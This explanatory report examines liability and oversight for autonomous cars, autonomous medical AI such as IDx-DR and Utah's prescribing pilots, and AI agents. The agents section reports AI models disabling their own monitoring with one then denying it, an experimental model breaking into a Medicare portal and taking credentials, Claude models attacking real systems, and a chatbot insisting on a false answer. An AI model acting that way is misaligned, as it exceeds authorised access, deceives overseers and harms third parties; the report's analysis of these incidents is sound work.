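The supervisor could easily become a moral crumple zone, because German law gives an individual employee duties that Britain gives to a licensed company. Germany reduces this risk in two ways. The supervisor has to act only when the car reports a problem, which is easier than staying alert for hours. And the vehicle's keeper, normally the company that runs it, is strictly liable to injured people and must carry insurance that also covers the supervisor. A supervisor who approves a dangerous manoeuvre can still be prosecuted for negligence.

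### What remote assistants do

Waymo's cars can request help from remote assistants, though they have no technical supervisor in the German sense. If a car cannot determine whether a road is closed, it sends video and a question, and an assistant answers or suggests a path while the car continues to steer and brake. A remote driver, by contrast, operates the steering and brakes through a data connection. California's new regulations set standards for both jobs, including training and licences. *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026) analyses a bill that would go further by attaching civil penalties to breaches of rules on remote assistants and emergency response.

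Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. At about 43 cars per assistant, they cannot supervise the cars in any ordinary sense, and their role is closer to answering requests for help.

Whether a car taking advice is out of the loop depends on the decision. By Baum and Laux's test, an assistant is in the loop if the car waits for an answer before moving, and over the loop if the car would move anyway but the assistant could stop it. The car makes almost all its other decisions out of the loop. In San Francisco, Cruise's assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but Cruise's rule did not require the car to wait for them, and it waited only a twentieth of a second before pulling over.

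A remote assistant can also make the mistake. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent an assistant a query about whether the bus had its warning signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings. A human was in the loop for that decision, and the human's mistake overrode the car's safer response. An assistant's mistake also gives an injured person a more familiar claim, because an assistant, unlike the car, can be negligent, and the employer would then be vicariously liable. If the assistant works for a contractor, as Cruise's did, the company may dispute that it was the employer.

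### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and it used a model to estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If so, the Waymo car had less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it would have had at 14 mph, because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed.

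NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The NTSB also investigated. Waymo's model compares how quickly a computer and a human would brake from the same speed, so it doesn't address NHTSA's question of whether that speed was right in the first place.

A slightly lower speed might have prevented the collision. If the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph before reaching the child, braking equally hard over the same distance would have stopped it completely from √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph. A slower car would also have travelled less far before its brakes acted. In the collision with the child behind the pillar, too, the machine reacts well, but at a speed someone chose for it. Many human drivers pass schools at 17 mph, though, and a court applying negligence law would probably not call that speed careless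 without evidence about how crowded the street was.

### What the safety figures can support

Waymo reported that its cars, over 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025, had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and about 80% fewer causing any injury. Differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance, and they are a strong argument against banning the cars.

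They are weaker evidence about deaths, which are rare. Roughly 1.2 people die in road accidents for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so average drivers would have had only about 1.5 deaths over the same distance. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

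The comparison also depends on Waymo's choice of benchmark. Human drivers do not report every minor crash, so researchers must estimate how many go unreported. The cars drove most of the miles on city streets in fair weather, and the figures do not show how they would perform on freeways or in snow. Fault is a separate matter. NHTSA (2026) examined 272 angle and sideswipe crashes in which another vehicle struck a car with its automated system engaged. In one, a passenger getting out opened a rear door into a passing SUV. A human taxi driver might have told the passenger to wait, but it would be odd to call the crash a driving error.

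California's older figures had a different weakness. Companies testing cars had to report each "disengagement", when a safety driver took over or the system gave up control. The California DMV says services running under a deployment permit were exempt, so the figures left out Waymo's rides for paying customers. The California Assembly Transportation Committee counted more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, and 61.5 million miles for Waymo's service since 2023. The new rules replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures, hard braking, stranded cars and police notices. This should help regulators notice faults like the construction-zone incidents, which would not appear in injury statistics unless a car hit somebody.

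## Medical AI that diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor

Medical regulators have let software replace a clinician only for jobs much narrower than driving a taxi, such as checking a photograph for one disease or renewing a prescription for a drug on a fixed list. These limits make the software easier to test, but someone still has to be responsible for its mistakes. The maker of an American eye test voluntarily accepted that liability, while a company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah at first tried to disclaim it.

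### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, which is called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment works best before the patient notices anything wrong, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks, but many never see a specialist. IDx-DR is an AI device that lets an ordinary doctor's office do the check. In April 2018 it became the first such device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared to detect the disease autonomously, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has renamed it LumineticsCore.

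A staff member with no background in eye care photographs each retina twice, once centred on the optic nerve and once on the area of sharpest vision. The software checks that the photographs are good enough, then looks for signs of disease such as bleeding and fatty deposits. If it finds more than mild disease, the patient should see an eye specialist; otherwise, the patient should repeat the test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, staff can widen the pupils with drops and try again, or refer the patient anyway.

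No specialist reads the photographs, so the human is out of the loop for the diagnosis but not for the treatment. A specialist examines everyone with a positive result, so a false alarm means an unnecessary visit for the patient. Nobody re-examines a negative result, which makes a missed case the more dangerous error.

The 2018 clearance covered adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The FDA advised against testing people with blurred vision, floaters or previous eye surgery. It also advised against testing pregnant women, because retinopathy can progress very quickly during pregnancy. The software can't enforce most of these limits, because a photograph of a retina does not show, for example, whether the patient is pregnant.

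### Missed cases and false alarms

The trial behind the clearance enrolled 900 people at 10 primary-care sites. Staff at the sites ran the test, and specialist photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes for an independent reading centre to grade. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports that the software detected 87.2% of the people who had more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not (its specificity). Both figures beat the targets set in advance, 85% and 82.5%. The software could produce a result for 96.1% of participants.

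The table applies these figures to 1,000 patients with usable photographs. About 24% of the trial's participants had the disease, but the share would be lower at many clinics.

| Per 1,000 patients | If 10% have the disease | If 24% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Cases detected | 87 | 209 |
| Cases missed | 13 | 31 |
| False alarms | 84 | 71 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 51% | 75% |

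If 10% of patients have the disease, about one in 65 of those with a negative result has it. That may still be better than relying on an ophthalmologist's examination. In earlier studies that the trial cites, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard. The software also detected 97.6% of the people who needed immediate evaluation, so most of those it missed had less urgent disease and would be tested again a year later. But the software could miss the same unusual pattern again.

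Later results from routine use depend heavily on which patients the researchers count. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* compared the software with an ophthalmologist's examination. The software's best figures, for severe disease, were a sensitivity of 94.4% and a specificity of 90.5%. These excluded patients without a usable photograph, and all the figures fell when the researchers included them. This matters for safety only if the clinic sends such patients home. If it refers them to a specialist, they only have to attend another appointment.

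### Why the maker accepted liability

Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company and led the trial, has argued that the maker of an autonomous system should be liable for its diagnosis when a medical practice uses it as directed. A family doctor buys the test because she cannot read retinal photographs, so she cannot tell when a result is wrong. If she were liable for errors she could not prevent, she would probably not buy the test. Accepting liability therefore made commercial as well as ethical sense. The argument is weaker for software that only advises a specialist, who can overrule it.

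The American Medical Association adopted a similar position in 2019. Its policy is that developers of autonomous AI are best placed to manage liability arising directly from system failure or misdiagnosis, and that they must accept this liability by carrying medical liability insurance and agreeing to it in their contracts with users. The policy is not law, and an association of doctors has an interest in moving liability away from doctors. But the reasoning is much the same as Guerra and colleagues' case for manufacturer residual liability.

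The promise may protect patients less than it protects doctors. Suppose a woman is one of the 13 missed cases and loses part of her sight. The maker will not blame her doctor, and its insurer will pay if she has a valid claim. But the published figures show that the test misses about one case in eight, so a court could find that the software performed as expected and was not defective. She would then bear the loss unless the maker had agreed to pay for every missed case.

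The surgery remains responsible for choosing eligible patients, taking the photographs, passing on the result and arranging the referral. If a nurse tests a man who complains of floaters, then sends him away for a year because the result was negative, the surgery has used the test on someone it was not meant for, and the maker's promise would not cover that.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that companies can test AI products. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The state's agreements with the companies are therefore the main control on what the AI does.

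The first pilot, from the company Doctronic, went live in January 2026. It covers renewals of about 190 common medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, depression and contraception. The AI cannot start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It verifies the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the pill bottle and checks the prescription against a national dispensing record. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It approves the renewal if the answers fit its guidelines and otherwise passes the case to a doctor. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the charge as $4.

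Utah had four such pilots by October 2026 (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). In one of them, Nolla Health began using AI on 5 October to issue new prescriptions, not just renewals, for mild to moderate acne. The AI chooses from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay $4.99 a month, upload photographs of their face in different lighting and check in weekly. Anyone who does not improve moves to a human clinician.

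Both companies withdraw their doctors in stages.

| Stage | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| A doctor checks a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

Accounts of the stages differ. KSL reports that Nolla's second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients. Dinsmore reports that Doctronic's first stage covers 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would be a much tougher test. The Doctronic column follows the signed agreement.

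### Who is liable, who insures and what stops the pilot

Doctronic is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system under its contract with the state, which both sides signed in October 2025 but the state published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The contract leaves injured patients free to use any legal remedy they already have, and requires Doctronic to cover claims against the state offices that approved the pilot.

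One clause covers doctors who are named as the prescriber on renewals but never deal with the patient. The state promises not to discipline them for relying on the AI in this way. Without that promise, such a doctor would be a moral crumple zone, because they could lose their licence over a decision they had no part in. The promise covers only professional discipline, so a patient could still sue the doctor.

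Doctronic said at the launch that it had malpractice insurance covering the AI. In its terms of service, however, the company said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that any doctor–patient relationship existed, and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. A court might have refused to enforce these terms against someone who had a stroke after the AI wrongly renewed a prescription. If the court had enforced them, the insurer would have owed almost nothing.

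In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that May, the state office called for removing the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap. It reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising the clinical judgment that exposes human doctors to malpractice claims. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, lists changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among the pilot's improvements. The office's later agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids user terms that limit the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output.

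These clauses preserve existing claims, but the agreement does not specify which standard a court should apply to the AI. A patient in the third stage has to show either that the software was defective or that Doctronic fell below the standard of a reasonable clinician, even though no clinician looked at the case. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the legal scholar Michelle Mello has called the contract murky on accountability for injuries.

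Utah asks applicants for a copy of their insurance policy before it finalises an agreement, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*, but Doctronic's agreement sets no minimum cover. It also sets few firm rules for when the pilot must stop. The state or the company can end it at any time for any reason, and the state can cancel it if Doctronic breaks its obligations and has no adequate plan to fix the problem. The agreement lists benchmarks, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but not the score the AI must reach before a stage ends. Renewals would not stop automatically after a serious injury, because somebody in the state office would have to decide to suspend them.

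### The first results

After five months, the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctronic's doctors agreed with about 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They thought the AI had been overcautious in 31% of the cases it passed to a doctor.

A second doctor then reviewed the renewals the first had objected to and usually agreed with the AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Because the second doctor saw only the cases the first had objected to, the extra review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 approved renewals and objected to 9% of them, they would have questioned another 59.

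The doctors also judged each case on information the AI had gathered, so they might not have noticed if it didn't ask about something. And they worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent evaluation.

About three months into the pilot, the state office's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disagreements it reported as minor to moderate at worst. These results are reassuring about the AI and its reviewers together, but they are little evidence about the AI alone, because a doctor approved every renewal in the pilot's first stage, which was still under way in August.

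### What 100 or 500 checks can find

Suppose the AI makes a dangerous error once in every 1,000 prescriptions, and that a reviewer always recognises it. The chance that a review of n prescriptions includes at least one such error is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The right-hand column of the table shows how high the true error rate could still be, with 95% confidence, if reviewers find no errors.

| Prescriptions reviewed | Chance of finding a 1-in-1,000 error | Error rate still possible if reviewers find none |
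|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 9.5% | 3.0% |
| 250 (Doctronic, first stage) | 22% | 1.2% |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 39% | 0.6% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, first two stages) | 71% | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |

Nolla's first stage would therefore miss the error nine times out of ten, and the two stages together would miss it more often than not. Reviewers are also imperfect, and if they recognise only half of these errors, the chance of finding one in 500 prescriptions falls from 39% to 22%. The early stages are much better at revealing common errors. An error that affects one prescription in 50 has an 87% chance of turning up in the first 100.

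Doctors can still find dangerous renewals by checking a sample, but it takes longer, and more patients receive one in the meantime. If Doctronic's doctors check 5% of renewals, the AI will have issued 60,000 by the time they have reviewed 3,000. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, about 60 patients will have received a dangerous one by then, and the doctors will probably have reviewed about three of those. If they check 10%, the AI will have issued 30,000 renewals by the same point, and about 30 patients will have received a dangerous one.

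Errors may also cluster in one drug. Doctronic's first stage covers 250 patients and a list of about 190 medicines. Most of those patients will be taking the popular ones, so the stage may end before doctors have seen the AI handle some of the others. Reviewing a fixed number of renewals for each risky drug would be better than counting patients. Reviewers also need to know what happened to patients afterwards, because a prescription can look reasonable on the day and cause bleeding a month later. Nolla's weekly check-ins should help.

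The amount of evidence needed depends on how severe the possible harm is, as well as how likely it is. Wrongly prescribing a cream that irritates the skin is a tolerable error because the patient can stop using it. Wrongly prescribing a blood thinner is less tolerable because it can cause serious bleeding. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. That many cases without an error would put the error rate below about 0.03%, provided that the test cases resembled real patients and somebody checked the answers properly.

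### What physicians' groups object to

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the system was live, and in April 2026 it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, because the doctor has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether side effects have appeared and whether the drug still works. Patients who renew without that assessment can stay on the wrong treatment for years.

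The state refused the demand for an immediate suspension. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that other medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The doctor's approval answers the demand for suspension, but not the objection to the later stages, when a doctor will no longer approve every renewal. The state has since formed a working group with the board.

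Another objection is that the AI may lack information a human could get. A critic told Drug Topics (2026) that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, but the AI cannot. The AI may also lack the patient's full medical record. The state argues in its memorandum that human renewals are often no better informed. Busy medical practices approve them in batches, telehealth doctors rarely have earlier records, and Utah's pharmacists can give an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone.

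This is a fair point about ordinary practice but not a complete defence, as the memorandum concedes. A pharmacist at least meets the patient, and past records matter most in long-term illness. The state office decided not to require records, partly because about a fifth of adults in Utah have no regular doctor. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and let them decline both.

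The memorandum is less convincing on the drug list. Its argument depends on the list excluding medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposes requiring laboratory results for two blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban, and for the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also recommends removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. The board's members had publicly raised concerns about such medicines, so outside criticism corrected a list that the original review had got wrong.

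The American College of Physicians (2026) told the board in June that agreement between the AI and doctors does not prove that the AI is safe on its own, and that doctors may trust its recommendations too readily. It opposes autonomous renewals until independent studies show that they are safe and somebody is clearly accountable for harm. Supporters of the pilot reply that delays also harm patients. The memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because people do not take their medicines as prescribed. But the state office acknowledges that it has no robust evidence yet of the pilot's benefits, so nobody knows how many of those deaths faster renewals would prevent. Keeping doctors in the first stage for 3,000 renewals instead of 250 patients would give much better evidence, but renewals would be slower and more expensive in the meantime.

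Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a company expands or changes an approved tool with less scrutiny than it first received. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs. Nolla is exploring birth control, and Fadul would like to treat acne patients from the age of 13. Five hundred good decisions about acne creams for adults are not evidence of good decisions about contraceptives, so the count should start again for each new drug or patient group, and after any major software change.

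## Software agents that act on standing instructions

An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal its user has described, for example by searching websites, editing files or making payments. It usually has a much wider choice of actions than Utah's prescribing systems, which can choose only from fixed lists of drugs. Most current agents use a large language model, a system trained on text, to decide what to do next. Many work from standing instructions such as "reorder supplies when they run low", so the user may be asleep or in a meeting when the agent acts.

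### Limits written in words

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. A cleaning robot can only drive, brush and stop, while an agent that operates a computer and browser can do almost anything a person could do with them. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide for itself how to reach its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved.

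A robot's no-go zone is a line on a map, which the deployer can check by looking at it, but a software agent's limits may be set by a sentence such as "delete the files we no longer need". The agent has to work out who "we" are and what they need, and the person who wrote the sentence can't tell by rereading it how the agent will interpret it. Technical permissions are more reliable, because an agent without permission to delete files normally can't delete them, however it interprets its instructions.

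A software agent may even have to interpret whether an instruction changes its other limits. A robot told to clean a hall faster never has to decide whether this allows it to disconnect its bumper. In October 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

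### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release. It gave the model research questions that users might ask and expected it to answer them from published statistics. One question was how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the model had difficulty finding the figure and took actions the company had not authorised.

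The model gained non-public access to Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. It ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI's models also obtained system settings and logs from the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, and survey totals from Victoria's health department. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they failed to get past access controls, and what they downloaded appears to have been public.

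OpenAI found all this while reviewing old training runs, after its agents had breached the AI company Hugging Face in July. The dates in the table come from two articles. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, and *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the dates for the other agencies.

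| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (Australian time) | The model gains access to the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia at an address for tip-offs from the public; it also tells Victoria's health department |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
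| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 18 September | OpenAI tells the crime statistics bureau |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator have been told |
| 23 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach |
| 24 September | OpenAI tells the Institute of Health and Welfare |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises and names all four agencies |

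The government went 83 days without a warning. For the first 54, OpenAI had records of what its model had done, but nobody had noticed the incident in them. For the other 29, its security team knew about the incident, but the company did not tell the agency.

The responsible company is much easier to identify here than in the mall accident, where the child's family could sue four businesses. OpenAI built the model, supplied the question, decided which safeguards to leave out and let the model reach the internet, so it was manufacturer, deployer and user at once. But probably nobody at OpenAI decided to look up skin medicines that morning, since the question came from a large collection covering many subjects.

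Some researchers at first doubted that the model had broken into anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported on 25 September that archived copies of the site suggested the portal might have been directing visitors to data that needed no login. That explanation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement three days later, because an ordinary visitor would not obtain credentials. Services Australia was still responsible for the portal's weakness, and in a claim for damages OpenAI could argue that the agency was partly at fault.

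### The harm and the explanation

OpenAI found no evidence that its model had accessed anyone's medical records. Services Australia had the clearest losses, because its staff spent days investigating and its portal was offline in late September. Common-law courts are cautious about awarding damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases, so the agency might find it harder to recover its costs than someone with a minor physical injury would. The loss of public confidence in Medicare was probably more serious, but courts do not normally award damages for that.

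The first explanation was also incomplete. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, it said in a statement that the model had retrieved some. The company may have learned more in between, but anyone who relied on the email would have had less reason to change passwords.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) quotes him as saying the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". Cruise had left the dragging out of its first reports to regulators, whereas OpenAI reported its model's conduct, but late and through the wrong channel.

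The government was also slow. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate". It also acknowledges that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, not for novel incidents of this kind. A security team that finds a weakness but no attacker may reasonably treat it as a routine repair, which would not normally be reported to the prime minister.

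### Consequences for OpenAI

The consequences so far have been mostly political. OpenAI promised a taskforce of outside Australian experts, which is due to propose better reporting rules by the end of the year. It also promised credits to help Australian governments and businesses with cyber defence, and it added network restrictions and monitoring to its research. More disclosures followed, including one about US government websites (ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026)). By 16 October the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to *Fortune*.

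*Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Australia's government has backed the review's 18 recommendations. One is to consider making AI companies report safety incidents within a fixed time. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. If companies had to report within 72 hours of learning of an incident, Services Australia would have heard by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. To do that, a law would have to require companies to monitor their agents as they run, or at least to read the logs promptly.

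The government also plans a new regulator with power to impose significant penalties. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reports that the government is also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Ordinary hacking offences are a poor fit for the Medicare case because they generally require someone to have intended the access or known about it, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have done either.

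A failure-to-prevent offence avoids that difficulty by punishing the failure to take precautions. Australia has used this approach since 2024 for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials, and a company has a defence if it had adequate procedures to prevent it. Courts would need some idea of what procedures are adequate for AI models. That might not be hard to judge in a case like this one, where a company gave an experimental model internet access and fewer safeguards than its public products have.

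### Anthropic's four incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where strangers could have downloaded it.

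OpenAI's model had a harmless task and did something nobody had asked for, whereas Anthropic's models were told to break into systems and did so, but the systems turned out to be real. The main mistake was therefore human, like marking a staircase door as permanently closed on a robot's map and then leaving it open. The people who set up the test were better placed than the models to know whether the network was isolated, and they could have checked before starting.

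Anthropic blamed its models as well as the setup. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it judged their behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what the company intends, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Engineers can use this assessment to train the next model to stop when it sees evidence that its surroundings are real. It does not reduce Anthropic's own responsibility, since a company that knows its models may ignore such evidence has more reason to check the network.

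At the Sydney hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner".

### What people ask for when they set only a goal

OpenAI presumably did not want its model to break into a government portal, but a user who gives an agent a vague goal may have mixed feelings about how the agent achieves it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025).

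In the main task, participants earned more for reporting higher rolls of a die. An honest report averages 3.5, so someone who always claims a six raises their pay by about 70%. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine report for them. The researchers varied how people instructed the machine. Some wrote explicit rules for what it should report after each roll. Others chose the data it would learn from, which came from honest or dishonest reporters. A third group only set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit as the machine's goal.

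| How the participant acted | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | About 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for the machine | About 75% |
| Chose the machine's training data | About half |
| Set a goal on a dial | 12–16% |

Someone who turns a machine's dial towards profit can get the same money as someone who writes "if the die shows two, report six", without having to spell out the lie. Köbis and colleagues also found that language models carried out plainly dishonest instructions more often than human assistants did. The most effective safeguard they tried was adding a specific ban on cheating to the user's own instructions, but a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may refuse more often.

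The experiments involved small sums and no identifiable victim, and people may behave better when they could lose a job. Even so, the results suggest that courts should be wary of a manager who tells an agent to "get the contract" or "bring our tax bill down" and later pleads ignorance of its methods. The Singapore majority in *Quoine* considered what the programmer knew or should have known. If courts considered only actual knowledge, dishonest managers could protect themselves by giving agents vague goals. Courts can prevent this by asking whether a reasonable person would have expected that goal, with those permissions and no stated limits, to lead to a lie.

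### Purchases by personal agents

Vague instructions also cause trouble for honest users. Suppose a man tells his shopping agent to keep coffee in the house and spend no more than $40 a month. The agent signs a 12-month subscription at $38 a month. This stays within the limit as written but commits him to spending $456.

Attribution rules for contracts, such as UNCITRAL's Article 7, would normally make the purchase his even though he did not expect it. The seller could not see his instructions and had no reason to think anything was wrong. If the agent had ignored its limit and bought a $400 coffee machine, that purchase might well be his too, because the law often holds people to what their human representatives appear to have authority to do. The seller's position would be much weaker if its website had contained hidden text designed to manipulate shopping agents.

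The buyer may have other ways to get his money back. EU consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, though not some things an agent might buy, such as a hotel room for a particular night. American rules protect consumers against unauthorised electronic payments from their accounts, but generally not if they gave their access details to the person who made the payment and had not told the bank that this person was no longer authorised. A bank could argue that giving the details to an agent is no different. The buyer could also sue the company that supplied the agent, if its terms of service allow a claim and the sum is worth the trouble.

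Preventing the purchase would be better. A cap of $50 on each payment would block the coffee machine purchase but not the subscription, because each instalment is $38. The agent's supplier could instead ask for approval whenever the total commitment, including future instalments, exceeds the user's limit.

### Singapore's framework for agents

IMDA published its framework in January 2026, issued version 1.5 in May and updated it again in June. The framework is guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, and does not settle who is liable for harm.

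**Limits on powers.** Organisations should assess an agent's risk before using it, considering what it can do, whether its actions are reversible and how autonomous it is. They can then restrict its tools and access to outside systems, and give it an identity so that they can trace its actions. For example, an agent that only needs to read a database should not be able to change it. IMDA also distinguishes structural and rule-based controls from controls in the agent's instructions. In the coffee example, a payment system that rejects a purchase is a structural control, while the instruction about $40 works only if the agent interprets it as the buyer meant it.

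IMDA's framework accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. If an agent takes 2,000 steps a day and a person spends 15 seconds approving each one, the approvals take more than eight hours. The framework therefore recommends requiring approval at significant points, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. A person would then approve the deletion of a database, but most other steps would run with no human in the loop. Organisations should also audit the approvers, for instance by monitoring how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, which can reveal someone who approves requests without reading them.

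Several businesses may supply parts of one agent, so IMDA advises organisations to define who is responsible for what, internally and in supplier contracts. Version 1.5 distinguishes the companies that provide the platform from those that build the application on it. Users have duties too, and organisations should tell them what the agent can do, what data it can access and what users must check.

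The framework is sensible, but its checkpoints depend on something recognising that an action is significant. If the agent makes that judgment, it is again interpreting its own limits. The Medicare model was looking for a statistic and might have classed everything it did as research. A fixed rule blocking every site outside an approved list would have worked without the model's judgment, but would have made the model less useful for open-ended research. OpenAI has accepted some of that loss of usefulness with its new network restrictions.

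### Two wrong answers from chatbots

Agents also make statements that people rely on, and courts in Canada and China have reached opposite results in cases about such statements. In the Canadian case, *Moffatt v Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying his ticket, while another page of the same website correctly stated that he could not claim it after travelling.

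In 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave a customer, Moffatt, wrong information. The tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada argued that he could have found the right answer through a link in the chatbot's reply, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should know that one part of the website was more reliable than another.

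In June 2025, a man in China named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it gave him false information about the campus. When he objected, the chatbot said it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the provider there for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed his claim, Chinese media reported in January 2026.

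The court held that the chatbot was not a legal person and could not make a promise, and that the provider had not made one through it. It treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove fault. The provider had warned users about errors and used recognised techniques to reduce them, and Liang had not shown that the false answer had caused him any loss.

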